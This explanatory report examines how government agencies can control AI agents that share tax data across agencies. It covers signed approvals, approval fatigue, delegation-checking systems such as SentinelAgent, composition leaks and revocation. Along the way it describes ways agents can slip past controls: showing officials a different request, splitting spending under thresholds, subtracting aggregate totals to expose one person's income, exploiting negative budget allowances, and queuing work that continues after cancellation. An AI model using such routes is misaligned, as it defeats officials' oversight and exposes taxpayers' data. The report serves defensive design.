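Suppose again that the three agencies belong to the US federal government. An agent could ask any of five people to approve some part of the check.

| Person | Can approve | Cannot approve |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Starting the check, and using the answers to decide applications | Any request for tax data, its release or spending |
| Requesting official | The Housing Agency's request, for the stated purpose | The Tax Agency's answer |
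| Releasing official | The disclosure, as far as tax law allows it | The housing purpose, or the computing order |
| Funds official | A commitment of up to $5,000 | The disclosure |
| Applicant | Disclosure of the applicant's own tax record | Disclosure of anyone else's record, or spending |

One official's signature can't replace another's because each official is responsible for something different. The requesting official vouches for the Housing Agency's need for the data and may know nothing about tax confidentiality. If the releasing official treated that signature as enough, the Tax Agency would repeat the IRS's mistake of relying on ICE's word. Seniority doesn't change this, because the head of the Housing Agency may outrank the releasing official but still has no authority over a tax file.

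Some laws, such as the criminal exception in section 6103, also specify who must sign. The Tax Agency therefore needs a register of which offices may give each kind of approval, and its software should check every signature against it. When the releasing official is on leave, a deputy's signature counts only if the agency has formally given the deputy that power.

Applicants can consent to the disclosure of their own records. The Privacy Act allows disclosure with written consent, and section 6103(c) lets the tax authority disclose a return to someone the taxpayer names. If 1,150 of the 1,200 applicants sign, the Tax Agency may answer about those 1,150 but does not have to. But people who would lose rent support by refusing have little choice. For this reason, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats consent as doubtful when a public authority relies on it. Even when applicants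 have signed, an agency should still ask whether its own law permits the check.

### How an official signs the exact request

A log entry that reads "approved, 10:14" does not show whether the official saw 1,200 names or 1,300. For the approval to be checkable, the official should see the request on a device and connection that the AI agent does not control. Otherwise, a misled agent could show the official a request for yes-or-no answers and submit one for exact incomes.

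Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard from 2021, already provides for approval on a separate device. Its designers had in mind cases such as a call centre that wants a caller to confirm their identity by phone. The Tax Agency could use it for the releasing official's approval as follows:

1. Conventional software at the Tax Agency writes out the request, R, in a fixed format, with an expiry time and a number that it never uses again. It computes the digest D = H(R).
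2. The software sends the agency's authorization server the request, the official's identifier and a short code such as "RS-4417".
3. The server returns a reference number and sends the request to the official's phone.
4. The phone displays the request and the code, and computes the digest from the data it displays.
5. The official enters a PIN, and the phone signs the digest with the official's private key.
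6. The software, which checks with the server every few seconds, receives a token that contains the digest and the signature.
7. Before the data server opens any file, it computes the digest of the request it is about to carry out, R′. It continues only if H(R′) = D and the signature is valid.

If the agent adds a name, changes $40,000 to $30,000 or extends the deadline by an hour, the two digests differ and the approval no longer applies. The format must be fixed because the same fields in a different order would also produce a different digest. The code also appears in the agency's case system, so the official can match the prompt to a known request.

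CIBA covers the separate device, the code and the collection of the result. The official's signature is added to CIBA because otherwise only the server signs the token, so an auditor has to trust the server's record of what the official did. US federal employees already carry smart cards that can make such signatures. European banks use a similar method for online payments. The payer's approval covers one amount and one payee, and changing either voids the approval.

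The PIN should never pass through the agent. NIST warns that agents can use the mechanism for requesting human input to ask for passwords and other sensitive information, and an agent with the PIN might be able to approve its own requests.

A valid signature doesn't show that the official understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, people had approved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. If the releasing official's phone displayed only "run matching job 7781", the signature would be valid but would give almost no evidence that the official knew what the job would do.

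The phone should instead display the question, the number of people, the source of the list, the recipient and the form of the answer. Software should produce this text from the request, without using the agent's explanation. Anthropic follows the same principle in the automated reviewer for Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so that this reasoning can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision.

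### How approval wears out

In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to an attack in which criminals send a person repeated login prompts until the person approves one. An agent that asks for approval too often can have the same effect without any attack, because people learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The record then lists a human approver for every action, although nobody considered most of them.

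The largest measurements of human approval come from programmers. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

To find out whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

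Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. Still, the drop is large, and an official who approves queries all day would see more than 50 prompts in a morning.

Many people eventually stop reviewing what their agents do at all. In 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these prompts turned off.

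### Whether officials follow automated advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily, is a separate risk. The evidence from studies of public officials is more mixed than the evidence from the programmers' prompts.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child-protection workers in the United States who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, the workers made some decisions with an algorithm's risk prediction and others without it. With the algorithm, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers moved investigations towards children at greater risk but did not mechanically follow the predictions. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

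*Man and machine* (2026) reviews a study in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment 70% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much the tool influenced them, since they might have made many of the same decisions without it. Other studies in the review found that people often overrode the advice they were given. In one laboratory study, advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases.

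Frequent overrides don't prove good review either. The same paper cites sentencing research in which a defendant's race, age and employment predicted when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. An agency that measured only how often its officials overrode advice could mistake prejudice for independent judgment.

These officials were making decisions central to their own jobs, using advice to supplement their work on a case. A releasing official who approves agents' requests, by contrast, is briefly interrupted to review work the agent has already planned. The official's working conditions would probably resemble the programmers' more than the child-protection workers', unless the agency sends the official few requests and allows enough time to read them.

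### What US and Australian policy requires

Staff cuts make that harder. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). Rojas wanted agents to do the work and report back, but he said they should have minimal privileges and run without a person only where an agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

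Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent could do, but they don't replace a legally required approval. If the law lets only the releasing official approve a disclosure, the agency can't hand that decision to software because of a staff shortage. It can only change how often the official has to make the decision.

US policy does not rule this out. Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, governs federal agencies' use of AI. The White House list of memos showed no replacement in July 2026. The memo's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used this way to decide access to public housing or continued eligibility for benefits.

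Agencies must ensure "suitable" human oversight of high-impact AI. They must also test the system, have someone outside the development team review its likely effects, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers and exempt small pilots.

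These practices don't require a person to approve each action. The signature accepting the risk covers the system as a whole, so it can't replace the releasing official's approval of a disclosure. The Housing Agency's agent would probably count as high-impact if its findings were the main reason for refusing support. But the Tax Agency's yes-or-no program might not count as AI, because OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. The release of tax data could therefore fall outside the memo, although section 6103 would still apply.

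Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced guidance specifically for AI agents on June 4, as an addition to the government's technical standard for AI. The guidance requires agencies to make a human accountable for agents' decisions, including outcomes that several agents produce together. It also requires them to keep a human either "in the loop", deciding before the agent acts, or "on the loop", watching it work and able to step in. The listed measures include human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

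The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) guidance is weaker on approvals than on kill switches, which stop an agent. Kill switches come under a criterion that agencies "must" meet, while approvals for high-impact tools, and safeguards that stop agents from bypassing approvals, come under criteria that agencies "should" meet. In the introduction, the DTA describes the whole text as best-practice guidance and gives human-on-the-loop oversight as its example.

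Human monitoring suits the Computing Agency's job because an official can stop it halfway and save the rest of the money. It is poorly suited to disclosure, because the Tax Agency's agent could send 1,200 answers before anyone stopped it, and those answers could not be taken back.

The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to set up secure and reliable ways for AI agents to exchange data. It suggests measures such as access controls between agents and defining who is accountable when data passes to or from external agents. These provisions don't determine which agency's official has the power to approve the exchange.

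### Approving every action, a plan or only the risky steps

An agency can require human approval before every action, once for a plan with fixed limits, or only when an action exceeds a risk threshold. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three similar designs. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

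| | Person approves every action | AI model refers some actions to the person | Person sets standing rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approval of every action was statistically reliable. The participants were ordinary consumers, and their sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short for them to tire much. The results are therefore a better guide to how people use each design than to how well officials would perform.

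**Approving every action** did best in Yan's experiment. It lets a person catch a problem that nobody foresaw, and it produces a separate approval for each step. But participants still let through about four in ten of the unrequested actions, and the rent-support check is far longer than 18 actions. 1,200 approvals would take the releasing official three hours and twenty minutes at ten seconds each, or 20 hours at a more careful minute each. This design makes sense for rare and distinct steps, such as the single $5,000 order.

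Under a bounded plan, the official reads and signs one request, and software enforces its limits. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce consent fatigue. People also seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for a better design rather than safety objections, but they still suggest that users read the plans.

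The poor result for standing rules in Yan's experiment is only weak evidence against this design, because Yan did not test a plan that names 1,200 people, one question and an expiry time. The rules Yan tested failed mainly because they settled much less in advance. Participants could set each of four broad categories, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a human's approval at the time.

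People may also write advance approvals that are too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let it run practically any command. Vague approvals cause errors even when an AI model interprets them cautiously. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation. An approval for "income checks" could lead to the same error, so the plan needs exact fields that conventional software can compare.

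The other danger is that if the releasing official overlooks a mistake in the plan, the software will repeat it 1,200 times, as the IRS's matching rule repeated a mistake with addresses.

With a **risk threshold**, software lets routine actions through and refers the rest to an official. This saves the official's attention for the requests that need it, and is probably the only one of the three designs that a short-staffed agency could use for unpredictable work. In Yan's experiment, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The design therefore also depends on how well officials judge the cases referred to them.

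Whose approval counts also depends on who decides which uses are risky. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for screening job applicants is high-impact. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI only supports a human's evaluation, but an agency that wants fewer reviews has a reason to describe its software that way.

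An agent can also stay below a threshold by dividing its work. If the Tax Agency's funds official reviews only orders above $1,000, the agent could place six orders of $900 and spend $5,400 without anyone's approval. The threshold has to apply to the total spent on the job.

For the rent-support check, a combination seems best. The requesting and releasing officials each sign the same bounded plan, and the funds official signs the $5,000 limit. Conventional software answers the questions that fit the plan exactly and refers doubtful matches, such as two taxpayers with the same name, to a person at the Tax Agency. Reviewing thirty matches at two minutes each would take an hour. A request for exact incomes is outside the plan, so it should not go to that person as a risky case.

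### Testing whether officials really review requests

If officials approve proposals without reviewing them, an agency's agents have more freedom than its policy allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes checking for this by recording how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal, and by auditing a sample of their decisions. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them before they can take effect. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags.

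The Tax Agency could occasionally test the releasing official by sending a plan with an income limit of $400,000, or with a landlord among the applicants. If the official signs it, the software cancels the request and the agency learns that the approval isn't working as a check. Review time alone would be a poor measure, since an experienced official might read a familiar form in 30 seconds and a distracted one might leave it open for an hour.

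Bounded plans produce few decisions to test. An official who receives ten plans a month, one of them planted, would face twelve tests a year. The agency could pool the results of several officials to judge whether the screen and the workload allow proper review, but it would need more tests before drawing conclusions about any one official.

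## Checking that a delegated task still serves its original purpose

A signed plan specifies the permitted question, the people covered and the deadline, and software can reject any query outside those limits. A query within them can still serve a purpose that no official approved. Suppose a Housing Agency employee opens a rent-support case in a neighbour's name, and the agency's agent includes the neighbour in its next batch. The Tax Agency receives a validly signed request with an existing case number and the permitted question, so its software has no basis for rejecting it.

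### What a scope can express

Mittal and Thakkar (2026) argue in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* that the problem arises because security mechanisms can observe operations but not the reasons for them. The same $50 payment to a merchant may settle an invoice or pay a bribe.

They distinguish two sets of operations. For a purpose P, A(P) contains the operations that the mechanism permits, and I(P) contains those that the issuer meant to permit. The limit is sound if the mechanism permits nothing else:

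**A(P) ⊆ I(P)**

The Tax Agency intends to answer questions only about people who have applied for rent support. Its software checks whether a person is on the signed list and has a case number. The neighbour passes both checks without having applied, and so is in A(P) but not in I(P). The agency could narrow this gap by also requiring an application that the tenant signed with a digital identity.

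Sound cryptography does not reveal a gap between a rule and its purpose. In one of Mittal and Thakkar's examples, a signing key is meant only for one project's software, but the rule checks only whether a file's name starts with the project's prefix, so a malicious file with that prefix gets a valid signature.

Even a perfect match between the two sets would not show how the data will be used later. The Housing Agency could obtain 1,200 answers for rent support and then use them to choose which tenants to evict. The query is the same for either purpose, and the Tax Agency would already have answered it before the evictions began. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. Its software turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the tools an agent may use, but the certificate does not prove that every later use of the data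 serves the original purpose.

A credential can also omit restrictions that were in the approved plan. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a general credential for sending mail, so the mail service accepts any message to anyone. The Tax Agency would have the same problem if its officials approved the $40,000 question and its server issued a token labelled "read income". Surapani and colleagues find this weakness in the major cloud providers' access controls, where an agent's credential does not record which task justifies a call.

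One partial remedy is to tie each tool to a declared purpose. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this for a shopping assistant and lists the data each purpose requires. The monitor can flag a request to use customer data for analytics, a purpose not declared in the policy, or to collect a date of birth for a refund, which doesn't require one. It would not catch the employee who looks up a neighbour, because that query has the correct purpose label.

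### When the same words fit two tasks

AI agents often describe tasks to one another in ordinary language, which makes purpose harder to check. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, wrote eight government requests that each have a lawful and an unlawful reading. Two of them could describe the rent-support check:

| Request | Lawful reading | Unlawful reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Cross-reference applicant data with external databases" | Detecting fraud | Unauthorised surveillance |
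| "Coordinate benefits information with partner agencies" | Processing a claim across agencies | Unauthorised disclosure |

A checker given only the words has to treat both readings alike. Accepting the request lets the unlawful task through, and refusing it blocks the lawful one. More training cannot solve this, because the text is the same in both cases. Patil also draws an analogy with Rice's theorem, which identifies properties of computer programs that no general procedure can decide, but acknowledges that the analogy is not a formal proof for ordinary language. For these eight requests, the argument from identical text is enough without it.

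It applies only to a checker that has only the words to go on. The Tax Agency also has the list of applicants, their case numbers and the officials' signed plan. These are better evidence of a lawful cross-check than any description an agent could write.

### How SentinelAgent checks a delegation chain

SentinelAgent is a design for chains of AI agents in US federal agencies. Every hand-over goes through a Delegation Authority Service, trusted software that issues a signed token only if the request passes its checks. The service is not a large language model and does not treat the text it reads as instructions. It enforces seven properties:

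| Property | How the service enforces it |
|---|---|
| No agent passes on more authority than it received | It compares the two scopes, as under the subset rule |
| Each subtask serves the original goal | It estimates this from the wording |
| Rules set at the start apply at every later step | It carries them into each new token and adds the receiving organisation's rules |
| An auditor can trace any action to the person who started the chain | It puts a digest of the previous token in each new one |
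| A detected violation can spread only so far | It cancels the faulty token and all tokens derived from it |
| Agents make only approved calls | It compares each call with a list before the call goes through |
| Agents return only approved kinds of output | It compares each output's label with a list |

Patil illustrates the last two with a disability benefits claim. An intake agent asks a records agent to fetch the applicant's records. When the records agent tries to send data to an outside address, the service blocks the call because the token permits only record queries. The records agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, and the service blocks that output because its label is not on the list.

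Only the purpose check relies on probabilities. It searches for suspicious words, uses a small language classifier to estimate whether the subtask contradicts the original goal, and corrects for false alarms. The service therefore contains an AI model, though a much smaller one than the agents it supervises.

The other six properties depend on exact comparisons. Patil used software to check all 2.7 million states that a formal model of them could reach, and found no violations. This is good evidence for the design, but a programming error in the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code could still break any of the six.

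### What the benchmark measured

Patil tested the system on DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios from 13 areas of federal work. Of these, 150 are attacks and 366 are benign.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Purpose check, before tuning | 13.3% |
| Purpose check, after tuning on 190 examples | 88.3% |
| Limit on calls | 86.7% |
| Limit on outputs | 13.3% |
| Limits on calls and outputs together | 100% |
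| All three | 100% |

Patil reports no false alarms on the benign scenarios for any of these combinations.

Patil calculated the 88.3%, unlike the other figures, by repeatedly training the classifier on four-fifths of the 190 examples and testing it on the rest, so it is not a share of the benchmark's 150 attacks. Before the correction step, the tuned classifier raised false alarms on 12.3% of benign requests. At that rate, it would stop about 148 of the 1,200 income questions if the Tax Agency checked each one separately without the correction step. The purpose check alone caught only 3 of 23 reworded requests (13%).

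The 100% result supports the use of approved lists, but it provides almost no evidence that software can recognise a changed purpose. The limit on calls caught 130 attacks and the limit on outputs caught the other 20, so every attack broke at least one list. None pursued an unlawful aim through a permitted call and a permitted output, which is the problem that the eight ambiguous requests raise. Patil acknowledges that an innocently worded attack of this kind would succeed. Adding the purpose check to the two lists caught no further attacks, and Patil values it mainly because it stops some attacks before an agent receives a token.

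The scenarios are also synthetic. Patil, who designed the defence, wrote them and constructed each attack category so that at least one of the three checks could catch it. In further tests, the service blocked all 119 attacks, including some in requests written by a live AI agent, but these attacks too mostly tested the limits on calls and outputs. Patil agrees that a benchmark built by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

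Another weakness of the output check is that, in the tests, it read only the outputs' labels and not their contents. A list of exact incomes labelled "eligibility result" would pass if that label were on the approved list. The Tax Agency could easily check the contents for the rent-support check, since software can reject any answer other than "yes" or "no". A written assessment of a tenant would be much harder to check, because it could have the right form and still contain biased reasoning.

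### Using the design between two agencies

A SentinelAgent chain starts with one user, and no later agent may have more authority than that user. A receiving organisation can add rules to the chain, but only to restrict what agents may do. Because the caseworker cannot open tax files, the Tax Agency would have to start a separate chain with its releasing official, and the software would have to check each action against both chains.

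The agencies would also have to agree on who runs the trusted service. If the Housing Agency ran it, it would issue the tokens that open tax files. If the Tax Agency ran it, tax officials would control a check on whether subtasks serve a housing purpose. A central body could run it for both, but that body would see every request. Patil notes that all the guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the service. The prototype signs tokens with a keyed hash, so any agency with the key to verify them could also forge them.

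Patil simulated a version with three copies of the service, two of which must sign each token. This protects against the failure of one copy. But if the Housing, Tax and Computing Agencies ran one copy each, the Housing and Computing Agencies could together approve the release of tax data without the Tax Agency. It seems better for each agency to run its own service and for the Tax Agency's data server to require two tokens, one from the Housing Agency's service and one from the Tax Agency's.

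SentinelAgent also does not yet represent consent under the Privacy Act. Patil plans to add a field that lists which records a citizen has agreed to release and for what purpose. That would help when an applicant's consent is the legal basis for an answer.

### When permitted requests add up to a forbidden one

All these checks consider one action at a time, or one hand-over. Suppose the Tax Agency also lets the Housing Agency's agent ask for the total 2025 income of any group of at least 100 applicants, so that the Housing Agency can forecast its budget. Individual incomes remain off limits. The agent makes two requests:

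| Group | Total income |
|---|---|
| Applicants 1 to 100 | $2,917,800 |
| Applicants 1 to 101 | $2,954,300 |

The difference, $36,500, is applicant 101's exact income. Both requests are within scope and serve the forecast. The agent could make them without a harmful goal, for example by running the forecast again after a late application.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this kind of disclosure "composition" and concludes that, of all the privacy risks it covers, composition is the one least addressed by controls on single steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that such controls fall short because an ordinary access rule checks only the agent and the proposed action, so it cannot enforce a condition that depends on earlier steps.

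Statisticians and database designers have long known about such attacks. Surapani and colleagues caution that the older defences, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to answers, do not carry over directly to agents that combine many tools. These defences should work better for the Tax Agency, whose service answers fixed questions about fixed records. Its software could store a list of who is in each group and withhold a total if the new group differs from an earlier one by fewer than 100 people.

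That rule would stop the two requests above, but three requests could still reveal one person's income. The agent could ask for the total incomes of applicants 1 to 201, 1 to 100 and 101 to 200. Each pair of groups differs by more than 100 people, yet subtracting the second and third totals from the first gives the income of applicant 201. Publishing one total for each housing district and refusing totals for any other group would be safer.

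### Session histories and budgets

For agents that use many different tools, Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes keeping a history of each session, the period in which agents work on one task. Software outside the AI model records H, the set of action types performed so far, and holds X, a list of banned pairs. It refuses a new action of type *a* if:

**{a, b} ∈ X for some b in H**

The Housing Agency's agent may need to read tax answers and, separately, to email landlords about payments. To keep these answers from landlords, the agency bans the pair "read tax answer" and "send external message". Once the agent has read an answer, the software blocks its emails for the rest of the session. The agency can also ban longer sequences, such as reading an answer, copying it to a shared file and sending the file.

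Each session also has a budget that limits the number of hand-overs, the total potential damage, irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains and the cost of computing. A sub-agent inherits the damage total that earlier agents have used up, so an agent cannot escape that limit by starting another agent.

*Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget so that the two cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. The next version fixed this. An agency that relies on such a budget should test how it handles unusual values as well as ordinary overspending.

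Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The list contains at least one pair that each forbidden outcome requires.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.
- The software admits actions one at a time.

Without the last condition, two sub-agents could each propose one action of a banned pair at the same moment, before either action was in the history.

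The hardest condition to meet is that the list must be complete. With a full list, the software blocked all 544 attempted data thefts in one benchmark. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. The history also does little against an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's other attacks succeeded even with the full list.

These controls also block some legitimate work. In another benchmark, the agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the software blocked those actions. In the rent-support example, the ban on external messages would also stop the agent from emailing applicants their own results. All the benchmarks are synthetic, so a real agency could lose more or less legitimate work than these figures suggest.

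Banned pairs would not catch the two income totals, because both requests are of the same type. Muruaga's history records the type of each action an agent took but not whom it concerned, so if the agency banned the sequence "total, total", it would allow only one total per session, even for groups with nobody in common.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) tracks broader properties of a session. Under one of its rules, a session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending information out or changing something. The properties stay with the session after the agent gives up the permission that introduced them, and they pass to its sub-agents. An agent that had read applicants' comments and their tax answers could not send emails, so conventional software would have to send the letters.

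This method assumes that the system discards the agent's memory when the session ends. It also cannot follow data to an unrelated party, which is a serious limitation for requests between agencies. Once the Housing Agency receives an answer, the Tax Agency's session history no longer controls what happens to that answer.

### Combinations across programmes and agencies

Muruaga's software keeps a separate history for each session, and in one test an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. Ordinary government work could combine data across sessions without an attack. Suppose the Housing Agency also gives repair grants to tenants with incomes below $38,000, and one tenant applies for both a grant and rent support. The Tax Agency answers "yes" for rent support and "no" for the grant. Each request has its own lawful purpose and signed plan, and returns only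 one answer per person. Together, the two answers show that the tenant earned at least $38,000 but less than $40,000.

The Housing Agency needs both answers, so this disclosure is probably acceptable. But every further programme with a different limit could narrow the range. To notice this, the Tax Agency would have to keep a history for each taxpayer across all programmes, sessions and sub-agents. That history would be sensitive too, because it would show which benefits people had applied for.

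The problem is harder when the pieces come from several agencies. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with AI agents that each held one table that was harmless on its own. (Vaidehi Patil, the lead author, is not the author of SentinelAgent.) In one example, a questioner combines a customer's name, purchases and insurance claims, and infers that the customer is monitoring himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. The 119 scenarios were synthetic and included legitimate combinations as well as harmful ones. The questioner received a correct plan for combining the answers, which made the test harder for the defending agents.

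Each cell shows the share of harmful combinations that the agents blocked, followed by the share of legitimate ones that succeeded:

| How the agents decided | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without a history | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Alone, with their own history and a list of sensitive combinations | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
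| Alone, voting several times, with any vote enough to refuse | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Together, with shared histories and a veto for each agent | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues favour shared histories because sharing blocks harmful combinations well and causes fewer legitimate requests to fail. But the case for sharing is weaker than this suggests, because two of the models blocked more harmful combinations when a single agent voted several times, and GPT-5 did so with only its own history and the list. Sharing helped the first two models mainly by letting more legitimate combinations through.

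Newer models may judge such requests better, but about three in ten legitimate combinations failed even under the shared design. Although some of these failures may have been the questioner's mistakes, an agency could hardly accept that rate for benefit applications. The shared histories also contained the agents' earlier answers. If the Tax Agency and a health agency exchanged such histories to protect a tenant's privacy, each would learn what the other had disclosed about that tenant.

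For routine requests, officials can do much of this work before any agent asks a question. If the Tax Agency approves ten standard questions, there are 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. Officials could review all the pairs when they add a question, and the groups of three that concern the most sensitive records. In the United States, the Data Integrity Boards that approve matching agreements would be well suited to this review. They would have to consider each new agreement together with those already in force, including agreements with other agencies that supply data about the same people.

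## Withdrawing authority, keeping records and assigning responsibility

Checks before a request goes out will miss some mistakes, so officials must also be able to stop a job that has started. Suppose the requesting official learns at 14:00 on Monday, five hours into the rent-support check, that the list of 1,200 names includes people who never applied, and cancels the request. By then the Tax Agency has returned answers about the first 400 names, its agent is about to look up the next 400, and the Computing Agency is still matching the last 400.

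The requesting official can withdraw only the Housing Agency's authority. That is enough to end the job, because the Tax Agency may answer only while the request has a valid housing purpose. But the official can't cancel the computing order, which the Tax Agency placed. Each agency therefore has to do its part:

1. The Housing Agency stops its agent and sends the Tax Agency a signed notice that identifies the cancelled request.
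2. The Tax Agency cancels every token it issued for that request, including its sub-agents' tokens, and blocks further look-ups.
3. The Tax Agency cancels the computing order, and the Computing Agency stops the job and bills for the work already done.
4. The Housing Agency blocks the use of the 400 answers until an official has separated the real applicants from the others.

Engineers could easily overlook the second step, because the Tax Agency's own access token stays valid if the Housing Agency cancels only the tokens it issued. The fourth step is necessary because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, withdrawing access cannot recall information a recipient already has.

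### When a cancelled job has really stopped

A "cancelled" reply is weak evidence that nothing more will happen. Under A2A and MCP, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a message and reserves a resource before it shuts down. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and uses the reservation.

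Zhu and Wang propose a fence, a check that rejects anything relying on the withdrawn authority at the point where an action would take effect. Each service also has to account for work it accepted before its fence was in place and for messages still in transit. The controller then reports whether the job has stopped, or that its status is unknown, as when a service fails to reply. In a small set of tests without outside services, a scheduled action still went through when the software only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority centrally. Adding the fence blocked it.

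For the income question, the fence belongs at the Tax Agency's data server, which can refuse to open a file whatever the agent does.

### How many actions can still happen

Suppose the agent works through the second batch at *r* look-ups a second, and the software checks a list of withdrawn tokens every *T* seconds. In the worst case, the official cancels just after a check. The software finds out at the next one, *T* seconds later, and by then the agent has made up to

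**N = r × T**

further look-ups. At 10 look-ups a second and a check every 30 seconds, N is 300. The Housing Agency could end up with 700 answers instead of 400. If cancellations come at random moments, the average is half the maximum, or 150. Any delay in getting the cancellation onto the list adds to the interval, so a five-second delay would raise the maximum to 350.

The same reasoning gives a limit for the other methods:

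| Method | Maximum late look-ups at 10 a second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that expire after 5 minutes | 3,000, more than the whole job | Nobody can stop a token early |
| Revocation list, checked every 30 seconds | 300 | The list must be up to date and within reach |
| Check before every look-up | Only those already under way | An outage of the checking service stops all work |
| Tokens that work for 50 look-ups | 50 | The agent needs 24 tokens for 1,200 names |

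Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* for the limit on uses because a faster agent uses up its 50 look-ups sooner but cannot exceed them. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step made 6,000 unauthorised calls with expiring credentials, 2,400 when it checked on use, 500 when the authority sent out cancellations immediately, and 50 with a limit of 50 uses. These results mostly follow from arithmetic, so they show little about how real systems behave. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so three sub-agents with 50 uses each could make 150 late look-ups between them.

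A check before every look-up seems justified for tax records. The job needs only 1,200 checks, and a server that cannot reach the checking service can refuse the look-up. Patil's SentinelAgent also requires a check before each use of a high-risk tool, but lets medium-risk tools check at intervals.

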